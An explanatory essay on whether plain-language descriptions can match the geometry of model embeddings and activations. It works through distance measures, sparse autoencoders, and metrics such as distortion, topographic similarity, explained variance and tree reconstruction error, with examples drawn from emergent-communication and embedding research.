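# Can readable descriptions match the geometry of a model's representations?

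## What is the difference between a readable label and a geometric one?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to stand for an input or a concept. A photograph of a small red car can therefore be labelled with the words "small red car" or with the several hundred numbers that an image model produces for it, which might begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. Both labels identify the photograph and allow comparison with other photographs. An English speaker understands the words because other English speakers use them in the same way. The numbers matter only in comparison with the numbers that the same model assigns to other things. For example, the vector for a small red car should lie near the vector for a small red van and far from the vector for a cat.

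Search engines and other software work with the vectors. People who want to check or correct a model need words, because they cannot read the vectors directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the vectors inside language models as rich in information but opaque to a human reader as raw numbers. This has led to interest in a label that would serve both software and people, a phrase in plain words that also specifies an item's position in the vector space.

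### Positions and distances

Two kinds of representation are common in this field. An activation is a representation that researchers read from inside a model while it processes an input. An embedding is a representation that a model produces so that similar items lie close together, which makes it useful for search.

Closeness needs a measure, and two are common. Suppose, for illustration, that a model used only two numbers per picture and placed the small red car at (3, 4), a small red van at (4, 3) and a cat at (−4, 3). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points: square the differences between their coordinates, add them up and take the square root. The van lies about 1.4 from the car and the cat about 7.1. Cosine similarity ignores how far the points lie from the origin and compares only their directions. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors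 x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The car and the van score 0.96, the car and the cat 0. The two measures can disagree. Another picture at (6, 8) would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the car, higher than the van's, and yet lie 5 away, much further than the van. Anyone who calls two items "close" has to name the measure.

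Rotating the whole plane 90° counterclockwise about the origin moves the car to (−4, 3), where the cat was, and the cat to (−3, −4). The rotation changes both positions but preserves all distances and angles, so a position has no meaning on its own.

Two models trained separately can also give the same input different coordinates, even when they arrange inputs in similar ways. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, illustrates the difference in coordinates with a "fluffy Persian cat" that one model places at 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and so on, in 512 dimensions, and another at −0.47, 0.65, −0.23 and so on, in 2,048. The thesis also reports an experiment in which a network was trained five separate times to compress and restore images of handwritten digits. The best two-dimensional view of each space, computed for that space alone, showed the clusters of digits in nearly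 the same arrangement. Applying the first space's view to the other four scrambled the clusters. Five runs on simple images are an easy case, but Maiorca also cites work in which networks of different designs arrived at similar arrangements.

Words are arbitrary too, since nothing about a car requires the sound "car". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, virtually all philosophers now accept that words are arbitrary, with a few possible exceptions such as onomatopoeia. But millions of speakers share the convention for "car", whereas each training run produces its own coordinates, which no community has learned.

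Closeness in a model does not always match what people find similar. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared distances in trained image models with three sets of human data. The rank correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that the model and people ranked all the pairs in the same order. A label that fits human judgement perfectly may therefore fit a particular model poorly.

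### Features as directions

So far each vector has stood for a whole item, but many researchers also try to split vectors into meaningful parts called features. A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that they take to stand for one concept, such as redness. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, list three assumptions, together known as the linear representation hypothesis: each feature is a single direction, the network represents several features at once by adding them, and only a small share of all possible features is present at any moment.

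A sparse autoencoder is a network that puts the hypothesis to use. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One activation might come out as

activation = 0.8 × direction A + 0.3 × direction B + error.

The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the weights from the activation, which are 0.8 for A, 0.3 for B and zero for every other direction in the dictionary. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its weight and adds up the results and a constant vector that the line above leaves out. The error is the activation minus this sum. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a quantity that Li and colleagues write as the squared length of the error plus a penalty for each nonzero weight. Without the penalty, the network could spread every activation over thousands of directions, and no single direction would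 be worth inspecting.

These dictionaries are big. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) used one with 82,944 directions, of which at most 64 could be active for any one piece of text. Their error can also be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to one language model, and the share of variation they left unexplained rose from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Even perfect names for every direction in the layer-22 dictionary would therefore have covered less than half of the variation at that layer.

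Training does not attach a word to direction A. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the objective rewards only reconstruction, so unreadable directions would satisfy it just as well. A person or another model names a direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they share. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes whether a learned dictionary is the right thing to name, arguing that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks and that researchers can study them without untangling anything first.

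### Why labels need parts

A composed description is a label built from reusable parts, such as the words in "small red car". Its meaning depends on the parts and how they combine. The alternative is to give each item its own name, as we do with people and ships.

Combining words lets a limited vocabulary describe far more things than a list of separate names could. A thousand adjectives and two thousand nouns make two million adjective–noun pairs, and a second adjective raises the count to two billion. Many of those combinations are useless, but the rest still outnumber the names a person could memorise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* makes the same point about language in general, that people produce countless sentences from a limited lexicon and limited memory. This already matters for labelling models, because a dictionary of 82,944 directions has more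 entries than most adults' vocabularies, and each activation is a different mixture of those directions.

Apart from storage, combinations have the advantage that a reader can understand a new one at first sight, whereas a new name is useless until someone explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the example of a sentence about a book thief who steals short books first because they fit better in large coats. Hardly anyone has met that sentence before, but English speakers understand it. A speaker who has never met the word "lugubrious", by contrast, has to ask what it means. The usual explanation, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is that we build the sense of an unfamiliar sentence "out of parts that correspond to words". Similarly, someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the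 dog is awake".

The entry also lists cases where this fails. A person may understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" but not "within a watch". "Big dogs and cats" has two readings, depending on whether the cats are big. "Book thief" and "biblioklept" have different parts but arguably the same meaning. The last two cases are a problem for anyone who wants words to specify positions, because an ambiguous description may fit two points, and two synonymous descriptions may fit the same point.

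In additive composition, a phrase's vector is the sum of one vector for each of its parts, so the vector for "red car" is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "car". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) works out how much computation this would save in models that match pictures to text. Such a model scores a label by the inner product x · y of the picture's vector x and the label's vector y. If the label's vector is a sum, its score is the sum of the scores of its parts. Ten sizes, twenty colours and five hundred kinds of object make 100,000 composed labels, but the model would need only 530 comparisons, one for each part. The paper calls these part vectors "ideal words", although they need not match the vectors of any English words. Where additive composition holds, adding vectors corresponds to combining the words in the label, which is the best case for a composed description.

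### How each label fails alone

A readable word covers a region of the space but doesn't specify where in that region an item lies. Colour is a clear example because distances in a standard colour space roughly match the differences people see. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that a distance of about 2.3 in that space is just noticeable under controlled conditions. A brick and a ripe tomato are both "red" but lie many times that distance apart. A longer description, such as "dark, slightly brownish red", still covers a region, though a smaller one.

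A readable name can also group items that a model keeps apart for reasons a reader would be unlikely to guess. Li and colleagues found that in an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, the step from Austria to Vienna did not run parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, although they had expected it to. The strongest axis of variation mostly followed word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. The label "country" is correct for both Austria and Switzerland, but it would lead a reader to expect the wrong arrangement. The expected pattern was much clearer after the researchers filtered out such irrelevant directions.

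Codes have the opposite fault, because they identify a direction exactly but don't show a person what it represents. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels such as 4:attn:429@2. Counting from zero, this means layer 4, the attention part of that layer, feature 429, at word position 2, which is the word "on" in "The man on the bench". A program can use this code to look up the exact direction and its exact strength. The code is composed in the full sense, because its parts are reusable and their order determines what the whole refers to. But composition makes a label readable only if the reader already knows what the parts mean, and nobody knows what 429 means. Knowing what feature 430 means wouldn't help, because the numbering in a learned dictionary is arbitrary, so adjacent numbers need not belong to adjacent directions.

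### Faithful and true

People outside engineering want both qualities too. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) sets two separate requirements for vectors that social scientists could use to measure meaning. Distances and directions should behave in stable, interpretable ways, and any vector should be traceable to readable text. A space could meet both requirements even if the text attached to each vector described it only roughly. The question about composed descriptions is stricter. If each item in a collection has a vector assigned by a model and a description in ordinary words, how much of the vectors' arrangement can a person or program recover from the descriptions alone? An ordinary reader must also be able to understand every description and find it correct.

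The recoverable part is geometric faithfulness, the degree to which descriptions preserve the distances, neighbours or positions of the vectors they label. Preserving positions is the strictest requirement, because positions determine all the distances and distances determine which items are neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the quarter turn described earlier keeps every distance but changes every position. Researchers have numerical measures for each of these properties, and a set of descriptions can do well on one and poorly on another.

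A description has descriptive truth if what it says is correct, whether or not it is geometrically faithful. The label "a picture" is true of the car, the van and the cat, but it isn't geometrically faithful because it doesn't show that the van lies near the car and the cat lies far away.

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, describe the reverse case in a thought experiment. A program assigns a random English word to each coordinate of a vector, so the car at (3, 4) might become "3 pelican, 4 arithmetic". Anyone with the word list can restore the vector exactly, and a classifier trained on the relabelled vectors would always agree with the original, because only the names of the columns have changed. The words are ordinary English, but they convey nothing about cars or the model. Simhi and Markovitch raised the example to warn that high agreement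 with the original vectors, including in their own results, could not establish that people learned anything from the words, so they went on to test human readers.

A false description can be just as faithful. Suppose a librarian labels every car picture "cat" and every cat picture "car". A program that learns from examples which vectors go with which labels will place the pictures as well as it would have with correct labels, but a human reader will be misled every time. Šekrst and Geld therefore distinguish identifying a vector from describing it, since a sentence can single out the right vector and still give a wrong account of what that vector does in the model.

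Descriptions also differ in what they are supposed to be true of. "Small red car" describes a photograph and can be checked by looking at it. The name of a feature is a claim about a direction inside a model, and it is correct only if the direction responds to what the name mentions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. A single label can be true of the input but not of the model's representation. For example, if a model's vectors don't encode size, "small" may correctly describe the car in the picture but correspond to nothing in the vector.

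## How can we measure whether descriptions match a geometry?

Suppose a model represents each of four objects with two numbers, and each object is labeled by its size and color. "Small red" is at (0, 0), "large red" at (0, 1), "small blue" at (3, 0) and "large blue" at (3, 1). Changing "red" to "blue" always adds 3 to the first coordinate, and changing "small" to "large" always adds 1 to the second. These labels seem to fit the space about as well as words could, yet their scores on common tests of geometric faithfulness range from perfect to mediocre.

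Several of the tests compare distances between vectors with distances between labels. Euclidean distance will do for the vectors here, although other choices can change the result. For the labels, the simplest distance is the number of words that differ. The four objects form six pairs:

| Objects differ in | Number of pairs | Words changed | Vector distance | Vector distance ÷ words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
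| Size | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 1.58 |

### Distortion

Write d_V(i, j) for the distance between the vectors of items i and j, and d_L(i, j) for the distance between their labels. Then

ratio(i, j) = d_V(i, j) / d_L(i, j)

distortion = largest ratio / smallest ratio.

The best possible distortion is 1, which means that vector distance is a fixed multiple of label distance. The four objects have a distortion of 3, because changing the colour word moves an object three times as far as changing the size word. Multiplying all the coordinates by ten would not change the distortion. Distortion is useful because it bounds the error for every pair. At a distortion of 3, a suitably scaled label distance is never wrong by more than a factor of 3.

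However, one bad pair can ruin the score. If a brick and a tomato are both labelled only "red", the distance between their labels is zero, so their ratio and the distortion are infinite, however good the other labels are. Two synonymous labels for a single vector have the same effect, because the smallest ratio is then zero. Vankadara and von Luxburg (2018), in *Measures of distortion for machine learning*, examined six existing versions of distortion and found this one sensitive to outliers and noise. One of the alternatives drops a fixed share of the worst pairs, and another uses only pairs of near neighbours. Vankadara and von Luxburg's own version divides each ratio by the average ratio and takes the variance of the results. A perfect match scores 0, and the four objects score about 0.20. This version can also give more weight to items that occur often.

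### Rank correlation

A less demanding test checks only whether the pairs come in the same order. List the distance between every pair of labels and every pair of vectors, replace each distance by its rank in its own list, and correlate the ranks:

topographic similarity = cov(R_L, R_V) / (σ(R_L) × σ(R_V)),

where R_L and R_V are the two lists of ranks, cov is their covariance and σ is a standard deviation. This is the Spearman correlation of the two sets of distances. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced it under the name of topographic similarity in 2006, in work on the evolution of language.

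For the four objects, the vector distances have ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, since tied pairs share their average rank. The label distances have rank 2.5 four times and 5.5 twice. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 12/√(16 × 12), or about 0.87. It is below 1 only because a change of colour and a change of size each count as one word in the labels but give different distances between the vectors. If the blue objects moved from 3 to 300 on the first axis, the correlation would still be 0.87, but the distortion would rise to 300.

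Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis, a method closely related to topographic similarity, to compare patterns of brain activity with the representations in computer models. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes how researchers compute the similarity of every pair of items in each of two vector spaces, then take the Spearman correlation between the two sets of similarities. The spaces can therefore have different numbers of dimensions. Unlike topographic similarity, the method does not apply directly to strings of symbols. To use it on phrases, researchers would first have to turn each phrase into a vector with a second model, and the score would partly reflect that model.

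Topographic similarity also needs a sensible distance between labels. Researchers often use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. Counted in letters, "car" is 1 away from "cat" and 2 away from "van", though nearly any model of images would place cars closer to vans than to cats. Counting whole words avoids this problem but treats all replacements as equal, so "red" is as far from "crimson" as from "blue".

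### Repairing the example

Both scores for the four objects become perfect if the label distance gives the colour word a weight of 3 and combines the two differences by Pythagoras' theorem:

d_L = √((3c)² + s²),

where c is 1 if the colour words differ and 0 otherwise, and s does the same for the size words. The label distances are now 1, 3 and √10, exactly those of the vectors, so the distortion and the correlation are both 1. The weight alone would have been enough for the correlation. If we simply added the differences, changing both words would count as 4 instead of 3.16, which preserves the order but leaves a distortion of about 1.26.

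None of the labels changed, so the original scores partly reflected a bad rule for comparing them. However, the weight of 3 came from the vectors. A reader could not infer from the words "red" and "blue" that colour counts three times as much as size in this model, so the reader needs the weights along with the labels. Many words require many weights, and a rule with enough weights can fit almost any set of distances, so it is safer to fit the weights on some items and compute the scores on others.

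### Nearest neighbours

Many applications need only the closest items. For each item, take the k nearest by label and the k nearest by vector, and count how many appear in both sets:

neighbour overlap = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k).

If we measure label distance by the number of words changed, the four objects score 1 with k = 2. With k = 1, the score depends on how the program breaks ties. The nearest vector to "small red" is "large red", but by label, "large red" and "small blue" are equally near to "small red". Ties like this are common with short labels, because a few words allow only a few different distances.

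A variant tests whether a description can be used to identify the item it describes. *Exploring generalization in NLA's*, a small reproduction of work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, used one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. One score was how often a rebuilt activation ranked in the top 10 among 500 activations from the same layer, which would happen about 2% of the time by chance. The paper also repeated the test with each description paired with the wrong text's activation. This control is useful because a rebuilt activation can score fairly well just by resembling a typical activation from that layer.

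### Fraction of variance explained

The tests so far concern how items lie relative to one another. To test positions, we need a decoder, a procedure that takes a label and returns a guess v̂ at the vector v. The fraction of variance explained (FVE), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to report the quality of their reconstructions, is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖v − v̂‖²) / (average of ‖v − v̄‖²),

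where v̄ is the mean of all the vectors. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Negative scores are possible and mean that the guesses are worse than the mean.

For the four objects, a decoder that starts at (0, 0), adds 3 to the first coordinate for "blue" and adds 1 to the second for "large" has an FVE of 1. If the labels contain only the colour word, the best guess is (0, 0.5) for red objects and (3, 0.5) for blue ones. The squared error is then 0.25 for each object, compared with 2.5 for guessing the mean, so the FVE is 0.9. If the labels contain only the size word, the FVE is 0.1. A description can therefore score 0.9 and leave out half of what a person would want to know, because FVE weights each property by how far it spreads the vectors.

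FVE measures the labels and the decoder together. A decoder with enough capacity could memorize the vector for every label in its training data and score 1 on those items, even if the labels were random strings. The score is therefore informative only on items held out of training. Even then, it doesn't show whether each word in a label contributes anything by itself.

### Tree reconstruction error

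Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a test of the parts. The evaluator writes down how each item is built, for example "large" combined with "blue", and chooses a rule for combining vectors, such as addition. An optimiser then searches for one vector per part so that the combinations come as close as possible to the model's real vectors. The remaining average error is the tree reconstruction error:

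TRE = smallest achievable average of δ(v, p₁ + p₂),

where δ is a distance, p₁ and p₂ are the vectors assigned to an item's two parts, and the same part must have the same vector everywhere. The word "tree" refers to longer descriptions, in which the parts are nested as in a sentence diagram.

The four objects have a TRE of 0. One solution gives (0, 0) to "red" and "small", (3, 0) to "blue" and (0, 1) to "large". Adding (5, 5) to both colours and subtracting it from both sizes gives the same sums, so a part's vector has no meaning without the others. If the large blue object moves to (3, 2), "large" adds more to blue things than to red ones. No choice of part vectors then fits all four objects, and the lowest possible average error is 0.25. A decoder that had memorised the four labels would still have an FVE of 1.

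Researchers have to restrict the rule for combining parts in advance, because Andreas proved that if every item has its own description, some rule always brings the error to zero by looking up the representation for each combination. The restricted rule can still have learned parameters. For messages where order matters, Andreas used Ap₁ + Bp₂, where the optimiser learns the matrices A and B along with the part vectors p₁ and p₂.

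TRE also needs a baseline, because a small error may only mean that the vectors lie close together or are easy to split. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides TRE by its value for the same vectors with randomly assigned attributes.

Andreas also showed how TRE limits the distances between vectors. If the part vectors lie within a distance of 1 of each other and of zero, and the rule for combining them meets a mild condition, then the distance between two vectors is at most the number of edits between their descriptions plus twice the largest reconstruction error. Dividing the coordinates of the four objects by 4 satisfies these conditions, and every vector distance is then smaller than the number of words changed. The distortion is still 3, though, because the result sets no lower limit on vector distances. A low TRE therefore does not guarantee a high topographic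 similarity, since very different descriptions can share a vector. For example, if a model represents sums by their results, composition is exact, but "1 + 7" and "4 + 4" have the same vector even though both numbers differ.

### The record of topographic similarity

Researchers have tested topographic similarity most heavily in emergent communication, where they train neural networks to solve a task together by inventing a code. They know the properties of every object and can count how often the code works, so they can check whether a high score correlates with anything useful. The measure is still in use, and *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) applied it to agents that forage together, comparing their messages with the positions and scores of the items they collected.

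*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) brought it into the study of modern neural networks. A speaker network sees a target object and sends a string of symbols, and a listener network tries to pick the target from a set of candidates. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and the only training signal is whether the listener chose correctly. In the first set of games, the objects were everyday concepts such as "cat" and "sofa", each given as a list of attributes such as having a tail. In the second, the networks saw only the pixels of simple computer-generated scenes.

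| Game | Candidates | Distinct messages | Success in training | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, up to 2 symbols | 5 | 31 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| Attributes, up to 5 symbols | 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 0.16 |
| Attributes, up to 10 symbols | 5 | 355 | 98.5% | 0.26 |
| Pixels, game A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | 0.13 |
| Pixels, game B | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | 0.006 |
| Pixels, game C (different viewpoints) | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | 0.07 |
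| Pixels, game D (as C, with colours and shapes balanced) | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | 0.06 |

In the attribute games, similarity rose along with success, and the messages had some visible structure. When messages could have up to ten symbols, those for 32% of the mammals began with the same two symbols. But in the pixel games, A and B had almost the same success rate, even though similarity in B was close to zero.

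In Game D, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour, a code that a person could learn in a minute. The score was low, probably because it also compared the messages with the object's shape and location and the colour of the floor, which the speaker had left out. So a low score can come from a clear description that omits things, as well as from a muddled one.

A score above zero doesn't prove much either, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs in a neural network whether or not it has learned anything. Lazaridou and colleagues found that untrained networks produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects, although the listener did no better than chance.

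Later work examined generalization, which is success on combinations absent from training. For example, networks trained on blue triangles and red circles might have to communicate about blue circles. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks in 141 settings and found a significant correlation between topographic similarity and generalization in only three. Most settings had ten runs or fewer, so a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to count as significant, and weaker ones could have been missed. But in one setting with many successful runs, the codes that were over 98% accurate on new combinations had topographic similarities ranging from 0.11 to 0.64. Across all settings, only 11% of the codes with a similarity above 0.5 were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. For a stricter measure of whether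 each position in the message carries information about only one attribute, the figure was 90%.

*Emergent Communication* (2022) found no link in games with photographs either, whether it compared the images by their vectors in a trained image model or by a list of attributes. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) reported one code with an accuracy of 0.92 and a similarity of 0.07, and another with an accuracy of 0.63 and a similarity of 0.33.

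Some studies do report that topographic similarity correlates with generalization. Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, cite a correlation of 0.83 as their reason for using the measure. *Searching for Structure* (2024), in which language models invented words for 27 combinations of shape, colour and number, found a correlation of 0.735. The neatly separated attributes in these games cannot fully explain the correlations, because the games of Chaabouni and colleagues had them too.

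The evidence is more consistent that topographic similarity predicts how easily others learn a code. Chaabouni and colleagues froze successful speakers and trained new listeners on their messages. The correlation between similarity and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners of the original design and 0.35 for listeners of a quite different design. Cheng and colleagues trained new networks to imitate 30 codes that all worked about 99% of the time. Codes with higher similarity were again easier to learn. These results are relevant to readable labels because people have to learn those too, although the learners in both experiments were neural networks.

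Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks and found that codes with a low TRE lost less accuracy on new objects (a correlation of 0.50) but tended to perform worse overall. Many of these codes were trivial. For example, a speaker that sends the same message every time has a code that is easy to rebuild from parts but useless to the listener.

TRE has a clearer advantage when words combine in more complicated ways. A blue circle is something that is both blue and a circle, but a good cook is not just a good person who cooks. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven measures on nine artificial codes for coloured shapes, six of which combined their symbols in less simple ways, such as negation or dependence on context. Several of the six scored low on topographic similarity and most of the other measures, as if they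 had no system. Only TRE, with learned matrices as its rule, gave high scores for all six. English descriptions are full of such combinations, so a low topographic similarity may reflect the measure's limits more than a flaw in the labels.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the labels are for. A search system that looks up items by description needs the right neighbours, and errors among distant items hardly affect it. If a program will put the rebuilt vector back into a model, the vector's position matters, so FVE is the natural score, preferably with a neighbour test as well. The colour-only labels above had an FVE of 0.9 without separating large objects from small ones. TRE is useful when new combinations are likely to appear. If "large" and "green" have vectors learned from other objects, their sum predicts where a large green object should lie before anyone has seen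 one.

Rank correlation is a reasonable first check when the two distances have no common unit, as with words and coordinates. It shouldn't be used as a measure of usefulness, because it did not reliably track usefulness in the communication games. Distortion is worth computing for small, controlled vocabularies where every item has its own label and someone needs a guarantee for every pair. For free text, distortion will often be infinite.

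All of these scores need a comparison with shuffled labels, as the untrained networks and the trivial codes show. None of them would detect the librarian's swap of "car" and "cat".

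## Which distances should a description be faithful to?

The tests in the previous section take the distances between vectors as given, but training doesn't always determine them. In some models, an engineer can stretch the space along one axis and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the vectors can have different nearest neighbours, so descriptions that matched the old neighbours may not match the new ones.

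### Stretching an axis

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed models that recommend items such as films. These models give each user and item a vector, and the inner product of their vectors predicts how much the user will like the item. Companies often also use the item vectors to find similar items by cosine similarity.

Suppose film F is at (1, 1), film G at (1, 0), film H at (0, 1) and a user at (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3, 2 and 1. Now triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three. The two changes cancel in every inner product, so all predictions stay the same, but the cosines do not:

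| Version | F | G | H | User | Predictions | cos(F, G) | cos(F, H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First axis of films tripled | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (⅔, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Second axis of films tripled | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, ⅓) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The film most similar to F is G in one version and H in another. Euclidean distance has the same problem. Tripling the first axis puts G at distance 1 from F and H at distance 3, and tripling the second axis instead swaps those distances.

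Whether this freedom exists depends on how engineers train the model. Let X be the table of which users chose which items. The model approximates it by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

In both objectives, the first term is the prediction error and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large numbers. The penalty λ‖ABᵀ‖² depends only on the product of A and B, so stretching doesn't change it, and every stretched version is an equally good solution. The other penalty adds up the squares of the user and item coordinates separately. Those sums are 9, 21.4 and 24.1 for the three versions in the table, so the original is the best solution of the three. In general, this second objective determines the vectors up to a rotation, which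 doesn't affect cosines.

The objective that allows stretching is a practical choice, since Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it predicted unseen data better. They also show that, in the extreme case where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted stretch makes the cosine between any two different items zero, as if no item resembled any other. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect similar problems in deep networks but did not test any.

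Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the axes can't be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching one would generally change the vectors' lengths. Cosine and Euclidean distance then also give the same neighbours, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos(x, y). Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. Many modern embedding models train on unit vectors, so the worst case doesn't apply to them. But the cosines may not be meaningful even when they are unique, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether their well-behaved objective gives the best measure of similarity.

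### An inner product for language models

Language models have the same freedom at their last step, in a stronger form. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix M and every text vector by the inverse transpose of M leaves every probability unchanged. M can skew the space as well as stretch it, so the same probabilities allow almost any angle between two word vectors.

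Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept that a finished model contains particular numbers whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that researchers need to show that the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing any broader conclusion from it. The geometry of one released model is enough for labelling that model, but not for a claim about how language models in general organise their concepts.

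Park and colleagues tried to choose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once. The direction for a concept is the average difference across pairs such as "king" and "queen". A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular, so that their inner product is 0.

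To find one, Park and colleagues assumed that a causal inner product exists and that the model has enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. They also assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is statistically independent of its value on a separable one. For example, learning that a word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension. With no principle for choosing these numbers, Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives

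⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where x and y are differences between word vectors and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to rescaling the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions, which statisticians call whitening. It removes the arbitrariness, because multiplying the word vectors by M changes the covariance matrix in a way that exactly cancels M.

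Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open language model. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, but related concepts, such as those involving verb forms, were not. The researchers were surprised that the ordinary inner product also showed some of this structure. Under that inner product, however, the contrast between common and rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts.

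Whitening the three films with their own covariance matrix puts every pair √6, or about 2.45, apart in all three versions of the table. This removes the effect of the stretch, but also any information about which films are more alike. The same happens with any three points in a plane that are not on one line.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the causal inner product in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot separate all the words perfectly, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. They found that words for joy were nearly at right angles to the direction for sadness in the whitened vectors of the language model Gemma-2B, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. They found the same pattern for categories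 of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for word vectors from an untrained model.

Right angles between separable concepts are therefore weak evidence that the causal inner product captures meaning. The overlaps between related concepts could be better evidence, but some also have a simpler explanation. For example, the English-to-French and French-to-Spanish directions overlap, but this could be because both contain the vectors of French words.

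### Cosine and linguistic information

Even when a model's coordinates are fixed, its cosines may not reflect the information its vectors carry. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested this with four BERT-family language models. They represented each sentence by the average of its word-piece vectors, by the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, and by the vector of one random word piece. They then compared the cosines between these versions with how well each version performed on 216 linguistic tasks, in which a simple linear classifier had to recover properties such as grammatical agreement from the vectors.

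In Electra, the average vector and the marker vector were almost at right angles, but their mean scores on tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning were very close. The random piece's vector was close to the average vector in cosine but scored much lower. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but their scores were very different.

A possible explanation was that Electra's average and marker vectors held the same information in different forms. To check, Nastase and Merlo trained a network to recognise a sentence's pattern of noun, verb and prepositional phrases from one type of vector, then tested it on the others. The network still worked for Electra, so the vectors held at least this information in a common form, even though they were nearly at right angles.

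This is possible because a linear classifier can use a direction that contributes little to the cosine. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of about 0.01, but a classifier that uses only the first coordinate treats them as identical. However, Nastase and Merlo compared versions of the same sentence, whereas search systems use cosine similarity to compare different sentences within one version.

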